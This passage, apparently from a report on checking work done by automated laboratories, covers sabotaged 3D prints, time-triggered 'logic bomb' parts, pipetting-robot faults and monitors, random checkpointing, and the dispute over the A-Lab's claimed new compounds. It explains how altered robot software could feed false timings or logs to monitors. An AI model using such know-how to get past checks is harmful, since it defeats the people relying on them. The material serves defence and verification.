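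The perfect motion score comes from only 10 good and 12 bad traces, made by a small robot arm with its plastic feeder removed. The classifier also needs examples of the bad prints in advance, a weakness that *Trustworthy Cyber Physical Additive Manufacturing with Untrusted Controllers* points out. Bayens and colleagues report 100% accuracy when motion data supplements sound data, but they tested the two on different machines, so the figure is more a projection than a result.

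They also tried a full-size design for part of an artificial knee. The attack replaced a 60% infill with a 20% one in a different pattern, and the sound check could detect this within six minutes, or 4% of the printing time. Weighing the finished part would almost certainly have revealed such a large change too, but only after two and a half hours of printing.

The laser scan for the markers used Raman spectroscopy, which identifies molecules from small changes in the colour of scattered light. It correctly separated 226 samples of plain plastic from 179 with gold and 71 with dye, but it reached only about 0.3 mm below the surface. Dye on the surface also gave a stronger signal than dye mixed into the plastic, so a buyer who checked only for the signal might accept an ordinary part coated with dye.

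CT can image deeper, but the gold clumped unevenly and the researchers could not make filament with enough of it. For the final test, they used commercial filament filled with stainless steel, which they note is unsuitable for the body, and shrank the implant to fit the scanner. The scan showed the steel where the G-code specified, along with two blobs where the second nozzle had started.

Rutgers University's news release on the work, *Defeating Cyberattacks on 3D Printers*, says that scanning reveals whether the particles have shifted or the object has holes or other defects. The tests show only that a scanner can distinguish marked plastic and locate a heavily marked layer. The researchers did not scan a sabotaged part in which the markers had moved.

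The markers mainly add evidence that the maker used the buyer's own material and put it in the planned places. Ordinary CT could show the 4 mm void in a solid corner of the bracket without them. If the void lay in unmarked plastic between two marked layers, those layers might still look correct.

### Parts that change after delivery

A sabotaged part can pass every test on the day it arrives. *Physical Logic Bombs in 3D Printers via Emerging 4D Techniques (2021)* describes an attack called Mystique, which uses materials that change shape or strength when something triggers them. In software, a "logic bomb" is harmful code that stays inactive until a condition is met. The fourth dimension in "4D" printing is time, because the object changes after printing.

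One simple way to make such an object is to join two materials that expand by different amounts when heated. The pair bends as it warms, like the metal strip in an old thermostat. A bracket with a hidden strip of this kind could be straight in the buyer's workshop but bend when mounted on a wall above a radiator.

The researchers tried Mystique on several printed objects and report that it evaded earlier countermeasures. It probably evades monitors that follow the printer's movements because those movements don't have to change. If someone swaps the filament for a different blend, the nozzle can follow the same path at the same speed, so the sound, motor currents and pulse counts can match those of a good print. The bracket may also have the right size and nearly the right weight until the trigger arrives.

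One proposed check uses an electrical sensor to examine the filament before printing. It can detect a change of 0.1 mm in the filament's diameter or 10% in its composition. If the bracket's 1.75 mm filament were 0.1 mm too thin, each metre would contain about 11% less plastic, and a scale can detect a much smaller shortage than that. The sensor is mainly useful for detecting the wrong blend. A second check, made after printing, uses software to classify detailed CT images, and it identified attacks in a single printed layer with 94.6% accuracy. For a bracket with 200 layers, the buyer would still need a rule for how many suspicious layers justify a rejection.

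The buyer can also expose a few brackets to the conditions they will meet in use, for instance by keeping them at 45°C for a day with a load attached, then repeating the measurements and loading them until they break. A much hotter test would ruin good brackets too, because PLA softens at around 60°C. The 45°C test would reveal a change triggered by moderate warmth but not one triggered by water or sunlight, and nobody can test for every possible trigger. It is much easier to control what goes into the printer, by buying the filament independently and keeping a sample from each spool.

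## Check a laboratory robot's liquid handling

Whoever accepts the 96-well plate can't weigh each well separately, as the buyer of the brackets can weigh each bracket, because the wells are all part of one piece of plastic. A half-empty well is also easy to overlook among 95 full ones. Some checks therefore monitor the pipette during each transfer, and others measure the plate afterward.

### How a robot can log a transfer that never happened

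Most pipetting robots move liquid with a small column of air. A motor raises a piston, the pressure in the plastic tip falls, and liquid rises into the tip. When the piston comes down, the air pushes the liquid out. On a robot with no other sensors, a log entry of 100 microlitres gives only the volume that the commanded piston movement should produce. If the tip is missing or stops above the liquid, the piston still moves the same distance and the log entry looks normal.

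Liquid-handling errors can have ordinary causes. The inspection software in *BioMARS* (2025), a robotic system for cell experiments, has to check whether the tip has fallen off while drawing up liquid, whether someone has left the lid on a bottle, and whether a platform has failed to rise, leaving the dish out of reach.

A transfer can also deliver the wrong amount. According to *Development and validation of automated methods for COVID-19 PCR Master Mix preparation*, temperature and thick liquids affect the air column between the piston and the liquid, which can change the volume delivered. Machines whose piston touches the liquid avoid this problem. *Construction of a Calibration Curve for Lycopene on a Liquid-Handling Platform* lists air bubbles and clogging by dust or residue as other causes of incorrect volumes.

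A robot can also deliver too much liquid. *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026) describes RAINBOT, a robot that works the plunger of an ordinary pipette and sets the volume by how long its motor runs. An early timing setting delivered 8–59% too much, and the developers corrected it by weighing the water. In later tests they had to repeat four transfers because one delivered nothing, one delivered too little, and two used washed tips that still held drops of water. A leftover drop of 5–20 microlitres adds 5–20% to a 100-microlitre transfer.

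A robot can make every transfer perfectly and still fill the plate with the wrong liquid. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) notes that the robot relies on a user to confirm that the bottles, tips and plates are in the right places.

### Pressure, level, image, weight and colour

A pressure sensor above the tip can reveal many of these faults as they happen. A clogged tip makes the pressure fall too far as the piston rises, while a tip that draws in only air hardly changes it. Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) note in *AEGIS* that Hamilton's robots record a pressure curve for every pipetting channel and compare it with the range expected for that type of liquid. *A Study on Micropipetting Detection Technology of Automatic Enzyme Immunoassay Analyzer* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that first checks the pressure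 and its rate of change. If either suggests a fault, a camera photographs the tip and software estimates the volume inside.

Liquid-level sensing usually relies on conductive tips, because a tip's capacitance changes when it touches liquid. In a typical well with a cross-section of 32 square millimetres, 100 microlitres is about 3.1 mm deep and 50 microlitres about 1.6 mm. A sensor accurate to 0.2 mm could detect the half-empty well, but touching all 96 surfaces would take many tips or risk carrying liquid between wells.

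Setty and colleagues say that robots with pressure monitoring cost about $100,000–$300,000, and that the Opentrons OT-2, a cheaper robot common in academic laboratories, has neither pressure nor level sensing. Built-in sensors detect clogs well, but their readings usually pass through the robot's own software, so they can be tampered with in the same way as its log.

| Check | What it measures | Main use | What it can miss |
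|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure trace | Air pressure above the tip | Clogs, large bubbles, empty containers | Wrong well, wrong liquid of similar thickness |
| Level sensing | Height of the liquid surface | Empty or badly underfilled wells | Wrong liquid, foam mistaken for liquid |
| Camera facing the tip | Appearance of the tip | Missing tips, coloured liquid left behind | Clear liquids, small bubbles, small tips |
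| Weighing the plate | Total mass | Overall shortage or excess | Location, errors that cancel, wrong concentration |
| Dye absorbance | Dye in each well | Finding which well is wrong | Extra water |

### Weighing the plate and reading the dye

If one well receives only 50 microlitres, the plate gains 9.55 g instead of 9.6 g, which is 50 mg too little. The balance used to test RAINBOT reads to 0.1 mg, so it could easily measure this difference, but it could not show which well was short.

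Whether the deficit stands out depends on the robot. Suppose the volumes in good wells vary independently, with a standard deviation of 2 microlitres, or 2 mg. The standard deviation for the whole plate is then:

2 mg × √96 ≈ 20 mg

The half-empty well lowers the total by 2.5 standard deviations, which is suspicious but not conclusive. RAINBOT's standard deviations ranged from 1.1% to 4.5% of the volume and were largest at small volumes, and the tests did not go below 200 microlitres. At 4.5%, the plate total would vary by about 44 mg, so the missing 50 mg would be hard to notice. A robot that delivered 0.5% too little to every well would cause almost the same deficit.

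Evaporation also lowers the measured weight. By a rough estimate, an open plate in an ordinary room loses about 5 mg of water a minute, so the loss over ten minutes could be mistaken for a half-empty well. The laboratory should weigh the plate promptly or keep a lid on it. It also needs to know the robot's normal variation before setting an error limit. *RoboCulture* (2025) weighed what its robotic pipette delivered, compared the errors with the limits in ISO 8655-6, an international standard for testing pipettes, and had four experienced people do the same test by hand.

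Weighing the finished plate fails completely when errors cancel. Suppose half the liquid for well C5 sticks in the tip and then falls into C6. The wells hold 50 and 150 microlitres, and the plate still gains 9.6 g. To find this, someone has to measure the wells one by one, and the usual way is to put dye in the liquid and use a plate reader, which shines light down through each well. The absorbance A, which rises as less light gets through, is:

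A = ε × c × l

ε is a constant for the dye, c is its concentration, and l is the depth of the liquid. In a straight-sided well with cross-section a, the depth is the volume V divided by a, so A = ε × c × V / a. Since c × V is the amount of dye in the well, absorbance is proportional to that amount.

If a correct well reads 1.00, the weight and dye readings together separate several faults:

| Fault | Weight gain | Dye reading |
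|---|---|---|
| None | 9.60 g | 1.00 in every well |
| C5 half empty | 9.55 g | 0.50 in C5 |
| Half of C5's liquid in C6 | 9.60 g | 0.50 in C5, 1.50 in C6 |
| Dye stock at half strength | About 9.60 g | 0.50 in every well |
| Every tip adds 10 microlitres of leftover water | 10.56 g | 1.00 in every well |

The plate reader needs its own calibration, preferably from wells that someone filled by hand with a different pipette. The operator should also mark one corner of the plate, because rotating the plate 180 degrees swaps wells A1 and H12.

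The main difficulty is that many real samples have no colour, and adding dye may spoil the experiment. In that case, the laboratory can run a dye plate before and after the real one. This shows what the robot could do at those times, but it could miss a single bubble during the real run.

### A camera facing the pipette

Setty and colleagues' AEGIS system adds a webcam to an OT-2 to monitor the real plate. The webcam takes one picture a second against a black cardboard background. For each well, software crops the tip from four pictures, taken as the pipette draws up the liquid, moves, dispenses and lifts away. Together the crops contain 9,216 brightness values.

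Like the log-based detector for 3D printers, the software learns only from normal examples and gives each new example an anomaly score equal to the error in reconstructing it from a compressed version. For each well, principal component analysis compresses the 9,216 values to 15.

The researchers recorded 64 transfers with the robot's larger pipette, 26 normal and 38 with deliberate faults. They left out two with missing tips, which a separate rule handles, so the evaluation covered 62. They tested each plate using a model trained on normal transfers from the other plates, and set the alarm threshold from the tested plate's first normal well. This is a fair way to imitate use on an unseen plate.

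The software flagged 23 of the 36 faulty transfers and 6 good ones. Several metrics summarise its performance:

- Precision is the share of flagged transfers that were really faulty, 23/29 = 0.79.
- Recall is the share of faulty transfers that the software flagged, 23/36 = 0.64. The miss rate is therefore 36%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.71.
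- Average precision does not depend on one threshold. It ranks the transfers from most to least suspicious and averages the precision at each point where another faulty one appears. The result was 0.89, while a random order would score about 0.58, the share of faulty transfers in the set.

The chance that a random faulty transfer scored higher than a random good one was 0.80.

These figures make the system's decisions look better than they were. At the chosen thresholds, the software flagged 64% of bad transfers and 60% of good ones (6 of the 10 good wells that the researchers had not used to set thresholds), so it barely distinguished between them. F1 ignores good wells that pass, so flagging all 46 of these transfers without looking at them would give an F1 of 0.88. Ten wells are too few for a firm estimate, and the ranking results suggest that the anomaly score does contain useful information,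 although the thresholds did not use it well.

Detection also varied with the fault. The software found all three transfers that delivered only 25% of the liquid, two of three that delivered 50%, and one of three that delivered 75%. It found five of six transfers that dispensed nothing but only one of six with air bubbles. With the robot's small pipette, F1 fell to 0.47 and recall to 0.31. More training examples did not help, and Setty and colleagues conclude that the small tip covers too few pixels.

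### Live trials of AEGIS

In live use, the software takes the first six wells as normal and calculates a range of acceptable anomaly scores from them. If a later well scores outside that range, the software sends pictures of it to a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images as well as text. Only this model can trigger a pause in the run. In a second mode, the model examines every well after the first six.

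| Planted fault | Liquid | Caught by default | Caught when the model checks every well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested separately |
| Partial dispense | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Nothing drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Five trials leave a lot of uncertainty. A result of 3 out of 5 is compatible with a true detection rate from 23% to 88%, and even 5 out of 5 is compatible with a rate as low as 57%.

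Checking every well with the model helped when coloured liquid remained in the tip, but not when the tip had never filled. After dispensing, a tip that never filled looks the same as one that emptied correctly. The earlier picture, taken while the pipette was moving, is more informative.

Setty and colleagues attribute the failure with water to a physical limit of viewing a clear tip from the side. But they also report that the anomaly score found 8 of 12 water faults in the recorded set, as many as with red dye. They blame the live misses on the narrow acceptable range and the language model. With a false alarm rate of 60%, 8 out of 12 is weak evidence that the water showed up in the camera images at all. They suggest photographing the plate from above after the run, which seems better for clear liquids, and say that a prototype check after the run caught a partial dispense of water.

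The default mode is meant to save money by sending only 15.7% of wells to the model, which cuts the estimated cost per plate from $10.33 to $1.63. That share is lower than the method would suggest. The acceptable range extends 0.7 times the median absolute deviation on each side of the median. By definition, about half of the six reference scores lie within one full deviation, so more than half of ordinary wells should fall outside the narrower range. A laboratory should measure the share on its own robot before budgeting.

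On average, the robot stopped 13.3 seconds after a failed dispense. If a protocol uses the same tip for several wells, the next well may be contaminated by then.

### What AEGIS still takes from the robot

The webcam and laptop are separate from the robot, but they rely on it for timing. The laptop gets the time each command finished from the robot's programming interface, then selects the pictures from those moments. It also uses the time in the robot's replies to correct for the difference between their clocks, typically about 25 seconds. If altered software on the robot skipped a well and reported a false time for it, the laptop could select pictures of a different, normal transfer.

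To avoid this, the laptop could time the video with its own clock and identify each transfer from the movement of the tip. It would also need a copy of the approved protocol from a source other than the robot, so that it could detect if only 95 transfers took place.

The reference wells also come from the run itself, so they have the same weakness as a golden recording of a bad print. If a wrong setting made the robot deliver 70 microlitres to every well, AEGIS could accept them all. Weighing the plate would reveal the error immediately, because the plate would gain only about 6.7 g.

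### Rules for code and commands

A transfer can look correct on camera and still be a mistake. For example, if the robot uses the same tip for a DNA sample and then for the control well that should contain no DNA, it can ruin the test even though both volumes are right. The other part of AEGIS looks for such mistakes by giving a large language model the robot's code and 22 rules about laboratory procedure.

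Setty and colleagues tested five models on 24 protocols, after inserting an error into 13 of them. Every model found all 13 errors. The best three raised one false alarm each, for an F1 of 0.97. The models also found real mistakes in two Opentrons tutorial protocols that the researchers had labelled correct. Without the rules, the models still found every inserted error, but most raised six to eight false alarms. Each inserted error broke one of the listed rules, so finding all 13 does not show that the system would find a kind of mistake the rules don't cover.

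Other software applies rules to each command just before it runs. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, by Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, describes one such tool, built with the Hein Lab, an automated chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. It has 11 general rules, such as not moving an arm into a device with a closed door, and four specific to that laboratory. RABIT intercepts each command, checks it against the rules and, if a simulator is available, tests whether the arm would hit anything. After the command runs, RABIT reads the devices' status and stops the experiment if it differs from the expected status.

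To test RABIT, a collaborator acted as an inexperienced programmer and made 16 potentially harmful changes to the code. RABIT initially detected eight. It detected 12 after the researchers improved it, and 13, or 81%, after they added the simulator. It gave no false alarms. Wattoo and colleagues warn that these rates may not apply elsewhere, because they had no large collection of real errors to test.

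In one missed case, the collaborator deleted the command to pick up a vial, and the experiment continued without the vial. The gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera monitored it, so RABIT could not detect that the arm was empty. In another missed case, an arm could not reach the requested position and silently skipped the move. RABIT raised no alarm until the researchers repeated the case in the simulator.

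Before they added the simulator, the improved version had caught all six changes that could break expensive equipment but only one of three that would waste chemicals, for instance by spilling a solid. That priority makes sense for protecting a laboratory, but the person accepting the plate cares more about the second kind of error. A blocked tip would break none of RABIT's rules, because the command for 100 microlitres is valid and the robot reports that it finished.

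Wattoo (2023), in *Sarwat*, describes a similar rule-based system meant to stop attackers as well as careless users, with a detection rate of 75%. An attacker who changed 100 microlitres to 50 might still go undetected, since both are normal volumes. RABIT intercepts commands inside the laboratory's Python scripts, so it would probably miss any that reached a device another way.

Adding sensors would fill some of these gaps, but only if staff keep them switched on. Wattoo and colleagues visited another laboratory at the same university that had stopped using its safety sensors because of possible malfunctions and frequent false alarms. That laboratory would probably soon stop using a camera with a false alarm rate near 60%, too.

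### Checks at random times

When there is too little computing power to check everything, a monitor can check at random moments that an attacker cannot predict. *Secure Randomized Checkpointing for Digital Microfluidic Biochips* (Tang, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2017) analyses this method for small chips that move droplets across a grid of electrodes by switching voltages. A camera and a separate processor compare randomly chosen electrodes with the approved plan. The processor has its own copy of the plan and its own warning light. The analysis assumes that nobody has tampered with the processor or the camera.

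Suppose the chip has s electrodes and the processor checks k of them in a cycle. A stray droplet on one electrode escapes that check with probability 1 − k/s. If the processor checks only a fraction c of cycles, the droplet can escape in two ways:

- the processor skips the cycle, with probability 1 − c
- the processor checks the cycle but not that electrode, with probability c × (1 − k/s)

Adding these gives 1 − ck/s. If the choices in each cycle are independent and the droplet stays on the chip for L cycles, it has to escape every time, so:

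chance of escape = (1 − ck/s)^L

In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, s = 72, k = 5, c = 0.33 and L = 5. The droplet has a 97.7% chance of escaping detection in each cycle and an 89% chance of escaping it in all five. It would have to stay on the chip for about 130 cycles before that chance fell to 5%. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch a persistent problem than a brief one.

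The researchers also simulated attacks on two realistic chip designs, with at most 20 electrode checks per cycle. On a chip with 1,038 electrodes, a droplet that needed nine steps to contaminate a sample escaped detection 92% of the time. On a smaller chip for copying DNA, it escaped 66% of the time. Using some of the 20 checks to guard the points where liquids enter lowered these figures to 49% and 45%. The checks showed only whether a droplet was present, so a droplet with the wrong contents could still pass if it was in the right place.

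Shayan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020), in *How Secure are Checkpoint-based Defenses in Digital Microfluidic Biochips?*, objected that such methods detect an attack only with some probability. They used a program that searches all possible droplet movements for an attack that a given set of checks would miss. For four laboratory procedures, they found sets of checks that ruled out swapping or contaminating droplets, with 34–63% of the checks needed to follow every droplet all the time. This guarantee is stronger, but it assumes that the chip never malfunctions and covers only the attacks they modelled. Liang, Shayan and colleagues write in *Execution of Provably Secure Assays on MEDA Biochips to Thwart Attacks* that earlier defences were probabilistic because chips had too few sensors, and that a newer type of chip can sense the droplets itself.

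The same arithmetic applies to the plate robot. If a camera examined a random 10% of transfers and recognised every fault it saw, it would miss a single bad transfer 90% of the time, but it would miss a fault affecting 20 transfers only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). Tang and colleagues limited the number of checks because the chip might run 100 cycles a second on a cheap processor. A pipetting robot usually takes several seconds per transfer, so a laptop can examine all 96. Random timing is more useful for checks that interrupt the work, such as removing the plate halfway through to weigh it.

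## Identify what the laboratory made

A plate can pass every check on the liquid handling and still contain the wrong compound, because the reaction happens after the robot has added the liquids. In the Toronto screen, Liu and colleagues tested six oxidants for joining pairs of p-toluidine molecules into a dye, 4,4′-dimethylazobenzene. The wells containing hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, used up nearly all the p-toluidine but made less than a tenth as much dye as the best well, which contained potassium permanganate. Judging the wells by how much starting material they used up would have led to a poor choice of recipe.

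Anyone who accepts a chemical product has to establish its identity (which compound it is), its purity (what share of the sample is that compound) and its amount. Weighing gives only the total mass of the sample. A vial with 100 mg of powder might hold 60 mg of the right compound and 40 mg of leftover ingredients and by-products.

### Pair methods that miss different things

No single instrument can establish a sample's identity, purity and amount, so chemists usually combine orthogonal methods, which rely on different physical principles. A wrong sample that passes one test then has a fair chance of failing another.

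For crystalline solids, the usual starting point is X-ray diffraction (XRD). Regularly spaced layers of atoms reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles:

λ = 2d × sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the spacing between layers, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Each crystal structure produces its own set of peaks. Elemental analysis measures the proportions of the elements but not how they are arranged. For instance, a 3:1 mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide has the same elements in the same proportions as the compound Mg₃NiO₄, so elemental analysis can't show whether the oxides reacted. XRD can, but it gives no sharp peaks for glassy material and may miss small impurities.

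For molecules, a mass spectrometer measures the mass of electrically charged molecules, and the Toronto dye gives a peak at 211. About 1.1% of carbon atoms are the heavier carbon-13, so the dye, which has 14 carbons, should also give a peak one unit higher that is about 15% (14 × 1.1%) of the main one. In the weakest wells, the ratio of the two peaks did not fit 14 carbons, which revealed that a carbon-rich impurity was reaching the detector at the same time as the dye. The agent therefore reported its dye figures for those wells as upper limits.

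Isomers have the same atoms in different arrangements, so mass alone cannot distinguish them. A version of the dye with its two methyl groups elsewhere on the rings would also give a peak at 211. Peak height is also a poor guide to amount, because some compounds pick up a charge more easily than others. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) helps with both problems, because the position of each signal depends on an atom's surroundings and, with suitable settings, the signal's area is proportional to the number of such atoms.

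Suppose a laboratory dissolves 10.0 mg of the dye with 5.0 mg of a pure reference compound, trimethoxybenzene. The dye weighs 210.3 g per mole and has six methyl hydrogens, while the reference weighs 168.2 g per mole and has nine. If the dye is pure, the ratio of the two signal areas should be:

(10.0 / 210.3 × 6) / (5.0 / 168.2 × 9) ≈ 1.07

If the measured ratio is 0.85, the sample is only about 80% dye. A hydrogen NMR spectrum would not identify the rest if it contained no hydrogen, as with many salts. An impurity far below 1% could also be lost in the noise, and mass spectrometry is often better for detecting such traces.

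The identity of a piece of DNA is the order of its bases, which sequencing reads directly. A laboratory that receives one should sequence all of it and compare the result with the intended sequence. Common methods read many copies together and report the most frequent base at each position, which can miss scattered errors. If each base has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, only about 37% of copies 1,000 bases long (0.999^1000) have no errors. The combined reading could still match the intended sequence perfectly, since 99.9% of the copies are right at each position. To get a correct copy, the laboratory has to grow colonies that each start from a single molecule and sequence several of them. It also has to measure the amount of DNA separately.

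| Product | Method | Main use | What it can miss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | X-ray diffraction | Crystal structure | Glassy material, small impurities, the arrangement of similar elements |
| Solid | Elemental analysis | Proportions of elements | Whether they form one compound or a mixture |
| Molecule | Mass spectrometry | Mass, traces of impurities | Isomers, amount without a standard |
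| Molecule | NMR | Arrangement of atoms, amount | Traces, material without the measured kind of atom |
| DNA | Sequencing | Order of bases | Amount, scattered errors in a pooled sample |

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, relied on XRD alone to identify what it had made. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. They chose the targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated structures. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the products and measured each in an eight-minute XRD scan.

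The corrected and retitled article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describes how software then analyzed the patterns in two stages. The first stage used a neural network trained on 200 simulated patterns for each candidate compound, with distortions like those in real measurements. The software ran 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of its later connections switched off, and chose the compound that appeared most often. The confidence score was the share of versions that gave that result, so it could be high even if the right compound was not among the candidates.

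The second stage was Rietveld refinement, in which a program calculates the pattern a proposed mixture should produce, then adjusts quantities such as the atomic spacing and the proportions of the compounds until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. The A-Lab stopped if the target seemed to make up more than half the sample, and otherwise tried another recipe.

The software had no earlier experimental reports of the targets, so it used patterns simulated from their calculated structures. This mattered because many of the targets closely resembled compounds that chemists had already made.

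### How ordered and disordered compounds can be confused

Calculated structures in databases like the Materials Project give every atom a definite position. In real crystals, the atoms form a regular grid, but two elements are often distributed at random over the same set of positions. Chemists call this compositional disorder.

Mg₃NiO₄ is a good example. In the structure that the database predicts, each repeating block, or unit cell, has nickel at the corners and magnesium at the centres of the faces. Successive layers of atoms therefore differ. The unit cell is about 0.420 nanometres wide, and the X-rays have a wavelength of 0.154 nanometres, so the repeating pattern of unlike layers should produce a peak where:

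sin θ = 0.154 / (2 × 0.420) = 0.183

This gives θ = 10.6°, so the peak appears at 21.1° on the usual 2θ scale. If magnesium and nickel are mixed at random, every layer is the same on average, so the reflections from neighbouring layers cancel and the peak vanishes.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, found no such peak in the A-Lab's pattern. They concluded that the sample was a disordered mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides in a single crystal structure, a material that chemists had studied for years. The composition was right, since the unit cell shrinks steadily from 0.4214 nanometres in pure magnesium oxide to 0.4172 in pure nickel oxide, and the A-Lab's value of 0.4203 corresponds to about 26% nickel, against the expected 25%. Elemental analysis would also have matched the recipe, so adding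 it as a second method would not have exposed the error. The dispute was about how the atoms were arranged, not their proportions.

XRD can't always show how atoms are arranged. X-rays scatter from electrons, and in another of the A-Lab's targets, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, the tin and antimony ions each have 46, so the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could fit the measured pattern with leftover tin oxide and a known disordered compound related to the pigment Naples Yellow, so they saw no reason to assume a new compound.

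### The reanalysis and the correction

Leeman and colleagues went through all 43 claimed products, which were the original 41 plus two that the A-Lab team had obtained by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. The team had classed 36 of these as full successes. The critics found problems with the analysis of 35:

- in 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measurements very badly
- in 8, the team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted
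- in 24, nothing showed that the elements were ordered as predicted
- in 3, the identification was right but the compound was already known

Some compounds had more than one problem. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials, and that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

They had only the published graphs, not the samples or the original data. Their software had trouble tracing the measured points, so they reconstructed each pattern by adding the fitted curve to the plotted difference between the fit and the measurements. They acknowledge that this gave poorer data and do not claim that their fits are definitive. But a missing peak is fairly easy to see in a traced graph.

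Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, responded to early criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he posted extra data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

A formal correction followed in January 2026, a date given in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that they reanalysed the patterns by hand and that reviewers assessed the work. They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, which left 40 claimed successes out of 57 targets. They upheld 36 of the 40 and found the other four inconclusive from XRD alone. (These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues discuss, because the corrected figure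 leaves out the two made with human help and includes some samples that were less than half target.)

The correction also says that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, and that the original claims of novelty were open to misinterpretation. The original title included the words "novel materials", so readers had reason to take the claims literally. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues call the correction a retraction of those claims.

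The two sides' counts differ more than their current views of the samples do, because they define success differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if either the ordered or a partly disordered version formed, while Leeman and colleagues require evidence of the order that would make the compound different from a known one. A customer who needed any compound with the right composition and basic structure might accept many of the 36, but one who needed the predicted ordered crystal would have to reject any sample without evidence of that order, since disorder can change a material's properties considerably.

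Nobody disputed that the robots carried out 353 experiments with little human help, and Leeman and colleagues call this part of the work impressive. The mistakes lay in deciding what the powders were and whether anyone had made them before, so the logs could have been accurate in every detail.

Later work has changed how diffraction patterns are analyzed. *Dara* (2025) presents software that tests several explanations for the same pattern, and researchers have since used it on A-Lab samples. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), software analyzed the patterns of 16 samples, and experts then checked whether the target or an existing compound was present. Another eight samples had stuck to their crucibles, so nobody could identify them.

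### Reading the data again or making the sample again

Leeman and colleagues and the A-Lab team both reanalyzed the patterns from the original experiments. Reanalysis can catch mistakes in the first interpretation, but it can't reveal a contaminated powder or a misaligned instrument if the data look normal.

The same kind of check gave a more favourable result in the Toronto study of November 2026. Of its 28 wells, 26 gave usable data. The agent's ranking of the oxidants matched one from scripted peak integration, in which ordinary software measures the area under each peak by fixed rules. A separate integration with the instrument maker's software put the best wells of the three next-best oxidants at 7.4–8.2% of the top well, compared with 6.8–8.2% in the agent's analysis. The measurement uncertainty was about 13%, so neither method could reliably rank those three against one another. Three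 organic chemists also reviewed the signal the agent had attributed to the dye and judged it consistent with that compound.

All of this is good evidence that the agent read the data correctly, but the strongest evidence of the product's identity came from a new measurement. The researchers obtained a sample of the dye made by a published method, and it gave the same signals that the agent had identified.

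The amounts are less certain because people prepared only one well for each condition. If the top well had accidentally received a double dose of p-toluidine, the agent, the software and the chemists could all have read its high dye signal correctly and still recommended the wrong recipe.

Measuring the same well again helps less than one might expect. Suppose the true yield varies by 10% from one preparation to the next (one standard deviation), and the instrument adds a further 5%. The uncertainty in the average is then:

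- one well measured four times: √(10² + 5²/4) ≈ 10.3%
- four separate wells measured once each: √((10² + 5²)/4) ≈ 5.6%

The rules for confirming results in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) distinguish between remeasuring a sample and preparing a new one. Remeasuring does not remove any error made in preparing the sample, while repeating the test on a newly prepared sample can show whether the result recurs. The review also warns that orthogonal methods can share errors. For example, if powder from the crucible gets into a sample, XRD and elemental analysis will both examine the contaminated sample.

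### Retained samples, blind controls and an outside laboratory

To plan for these checks, a laboratory should write down exactly what it will claim, and what result would count against the claim, before it makes anything. For Mg₃NiO₄, it might claim that at least 90% of the powder is the ordered compound and count a missing peak at 21.1° as failure. If the laboratory waits until it has seen the diffraction pattern, it may be tempted to accept the disordered version.

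After the synthesis, someone should mix the product thoroughly and divide it into three portions, one to test immediately, one to send to an outside laboratory and one to keep. The A-Lab experiments in *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) already did part of this by storing leftover powder in uniquely labelled vials. The A-Lab makes several grams at a time, so there is plenty to keep. But a Toronto well started with 2 micromoles of p-toluidine, enough for at most 0.21 mg of dye, and any remaining oxidant could keep reacting in storage. Samples like these need several identical wells to provide enough material, and a way to stop the reaction before storage.

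The laboratory should then add blind controls, which are samples of known content that the AI system and the analysts cannot tell from the real ones. They need the same vials, similar weights and ordinary code numbers, and the list of codes must stay out of any database the AI system can read. The most useful controls imitate likely mistakes. For the A-Lab's targets, these could include:

- a well-studied disordered magnesium–nickel oxide, labelled as an attempt to make ordered Mg₃NiO₄
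- an unheated 3:1 mixture of the two oxides
- a pure compound that the software should recognise easily

If the laboratory reports the first control as a success, its other claims about ordered compounds need rechecking. For a dye, the controls could be a weighed amount of the purchased compound, an isomer and an empty well. A laboratory that sequences DNA could include a known piece with one base changed.

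The outside laboratory should receive coded samples, including some controls, without being told what results to expect. It should use its own instrument and reference materials and return the raw data. It also matters who handles the samples in transit, because if a vial is swapped, even a careful measurement won't show what the original contained.

If the outside laboratory measures the controls correctly but gets a different result for a retained sample, the original measurement was probably wrong or the sample has changed in storage. Matching results confirm what is in the vial but not that the recipe works. To test the recipe, the outside laboratory has to make the product again from its own ingredients. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls a result repeatable if the same laboratory gets consistent measurements under the same conditions, and reproducible if the result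 holds after a relevant change, such as a different laboratory or newly prepared material. If the outside laboratory cannot make the product, the written recipe may omit something important, such as how quickly the furnace cooled.

### Outside tests so far

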